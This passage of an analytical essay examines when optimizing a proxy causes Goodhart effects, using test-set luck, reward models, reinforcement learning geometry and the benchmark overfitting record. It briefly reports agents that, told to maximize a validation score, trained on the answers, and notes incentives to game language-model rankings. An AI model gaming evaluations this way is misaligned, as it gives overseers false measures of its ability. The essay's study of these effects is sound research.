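The luck in a test score can't meet the second condition, since it can't exceed 100 points. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward would prevent the effect they describe, and accuracy is bounded. A reader of the 2023 post suggested averaging many independent evaluations to reduce heavy tails, but doubted that truly independent ones are easy to get. A random test set of 10,000 examples provides 10,000 evaluations that are almost independent.

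"Catastrophic" is also a weaker claim here than it may sound. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that ending up no better off than without selection isn't very bad. Thomas and Kwa replied that they had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses a skill completely. They noted that when the error is independent of the true value, selecting for high scores can never make the average true value worse than it would be without selection. Their result is therefore only half of the strong version, because the average true value falls from its peak but not below its starting point.

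### Errors that depend on the goal

The result can fall below the starting point only if the error depends on the true value. Another commenter thought independence was implausible for most proxies that people worry about. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but in a world full of lifelike dummies they wouldn't. Thomas and Kwa agreed that such extremal effects are probably more important overall, and said they studied regressional effects because earlier work had covered the others.

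Light tails don't guarantee that stricter selection will keep raising the average true value if the error depends on the true value. A comment under the post gives an example in which true values are normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 for options with a true value between −1 and 1, and zero for all other options. If every option had that error, stricter selection would raise the average true value without limit. But because the best options have no error, very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre options with large errors. The comment gives 0 as the limit of the average true value. Working through the distributions gives 1 instead, because the best of the mediocre options have a slight advantage, but the example still shows that the guarantee requires the error to be independent of the true value.

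Luck on a test set has a milder form of this dependence. Because $\sigma$ depends on accuracy, luck tends to change the score of a model with 99% accuracy less than that of a model with 90% accuracy. Under the beta distribution used above, the expected population accuracy still rises linearly with the score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which optimizing a proxy does unlimited harm. The proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, so the proxy looks unbiased everywhere. But the error's tails are thickest where the goal is worst, so the highest proxy scores come from the worst options.

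Results on reward models suggest that dependence between errors and quality matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models by scoring thousands of texts and searching for unusual strings with high rewards. They found the rewards consistent with light tails, including for Starling 7B on texts written by a language model. But when Gui and colleagues used a Starling 7B reward model to choose programs, the results were worse than choosing at random. If the errors had been independent of quality, selection could not have done worse than chance, however heavy their tails. Neither paper makes this comparison, and it involves different kinds of text, but it shows why light-tailed rewards are not enough to make selection safe.

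### When improving the proxy costs something else

*Constructing Goodhart* starts from the similar observation that a proxy consisting of the goal plus unrelated noise causes no harm under a wide range of assumptions, and that harm requires a trade-off.

The post illustrates this with the story of Soviet nail factories that managers judged by the number of nails. Adding machines raises the number without affecting anything else, so the number is a good guide to how many machines to buy. Making smaller nails also raises the number, and may help at first if the nails were too big. In a well-run system, however, people have usually already made all the improvements that require no trade-offs. After that, more of one thing means less of another, and pushing the proxy far enough makes the overall result worse.

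A comment under the post suggests a geometric version. The goal is to maximize $x+y$, but only $x$ can be measured, and the available options satisfy $x^2+y^2\le 2$. If we start at $x=0$ and $y=1$ and increase $x$, the goal rises from 1 to 2, where we reach the edge of the circle. Beyond that point, more $x$ requires less $y$. When $x$ reaches its maximum of 1.41, $y$ is zero and the goal has fallen to 1.41.

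*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same thing can happen to agents in small simulated worlds. The paper describes an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible behaviours form a many-sided solid, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. If the true reward and the proxy point in roughly similar directions, moving toward the proxy raises both at first. When the agent reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face to keep raising the proxy, and this may lower the true reward.

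The researchers tested this with randomly generated rewards in grids, trees and random environments, using proxies that ranged from close to the true reward to unrelated to it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so optimizing a wrong reward did harm fairly often, but not in most cases. That percentage depends on how they generated the environments and proxies, so it isn't a base rate for real projects.

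Test set accuracy and population accuracy don't trade off in this way. A large enough network can memorize the test photographs without losing accuracy on others. This may explain why even deliberate attacks on a test set mostly widen the gap between the two accuracies and seldom lower population accuracy, although no study has tested this inference.

Accuracy sometimes trades off against things the benchmark doesn't measure, such as a model's speed or its reliability on data from other sources. Teney and colleagues found cases where models that did better at familiar hospitals did worse at a new one. Goodhart effects on those goals can be strong even when the adaptivity gap is zero.

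### The record of predictions from the worst case

The benchmark record still counts against a common inference about Goodhart's law, that if someone could exploit a measure, people who pursue it will ruin it. Statistical theory supported that inference for test sets, yet Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting on Kaggle. The majority-vote attack takes only a few lines of code, but ordinary researchers didn't find anything like it by accident.

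Hardt comes close to making this argument in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Hardt lists Goodhart's law among critics' reasons to distrust benchmarks and accepts the criticism, but replies that anyone who believes artificial intelligence has progressed must also accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. Hardt does not draw a general conclusion, though, and calls their success "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson".

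Benchmarks are also unusual because researchers have measured both the proxy and something very close to the goal in well over a hundred cases, without selecting for failures. Most famous examples of Goodhart's law were retold because the measure failed. The same bias seems to have affected early beliefs about overfitting on Kaggle. If anecdotes exaggerated the danger there, they may also exaggerate it for measures that nobody can check against the goal. No source cited so far draws this wider conclusion, and it holds only to the extent that other measures resemble benchmarks.

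Progress on benchmarks has also produced results that matter outside them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes the 2024 Nobel Prize shared by John Jumper and Demis Hassabis, for predicting protein structures, as the first for benchmark-driven research. This success is limited evidence about reused test sets, because the main contest in protein structure prediction uses new proteins in every round.

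Similar predictions are now common for AI systems that do AI research. Tom Reed, a podcast host, expects an isolated AI that improves itself against benchmarks to produce only a "Goodhart Singularity", in which it appears to approach superintelligence without doing so. The evidence so far is against the narrowest version of this prediction, that agents would overfit to the particular test questions. In *AutoResearchExam*, average results on hidden tests kept improving throughout 24 hours of search. But Reed is mainly concerned with whether benchmark performance amounts to general ability, which hidden questions of the same kind can't settle.

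### How favourable the conditions were

People who expect strong Goodhart effects elsewhere can reply that benchmarks were close to the case where those effects should be weakest. The test set and the population came from the same distribution, so the only error to exploit was chance variation in the test sample, which has light tails and shrinks with more data. Someone who understood this would have expected mild effects from any search that didn't deliberately extract the labels, whatever they expected elsewhere, so the small overfitting isn't evidence for either view over the other.

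Most of the searchers were also honest. Kaggle's prizes gave entrants no reason to inflate their public scores, and most academics would have considered training on test labels to be cheating. Small gaps under those conditions show how little overfitting occurs when people don't try to exploit a measure. When Bertran and colleagues told agents to maximize only the validation score, the agents exploited it by training on the answers. Allouah and Duchi note that language model rankings are now worth enough money to give developers a reason to game them.

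The researchers also couldn't change what they were measuring, since photographs of cats stay the same when someone trains a better cat detector. By contrast, in Goodhart's original example, economic policy, people change their behaviour in response to the policy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the most explicit argument of this kind. They simulate a recommendation system whose suggestions alter its user's preferences, and find a strong Goodhart effect even in that simple setting. They conclude that tests on fixed datasets are very insufficient, because they miss what happens once the algorithm changes its surroundings.

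The optimization pressure was also light by some standards. Choosing one of 15,000 published models takes less than 14 bits of information. Stronger optimization against a reward model can lower the true reward.

Manheim and Garrabrant described the regressional type of Goodhart effect before the ImageNet replication appeared, and noted that options with high scores remain better than average under it. So although many people did expect severe overfitting, the distinction between types was not invented afterward to explain away a failed prediction.

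How much the benchmark record should change someone's mind therefore depends on what they would have predicted. Suppose someone gave even odds to two views: that optimizing almost any proxy hard produces strong Goodhart effects, or that these effects also require a systematic error, a trade-off or an adversary. If they thought the benchmark record was five times as likely under the second view, their probability for the first should fall from 50% to about 17%. Someone who already held the second view learns little from the record about proxies with systematic errors, such as reward models. They do learn that thousands of people can react to the same scores for years without turning luck into a large error. The theory of light tails alone didn't establish this, because it assumes that nobody adapts to the scores.
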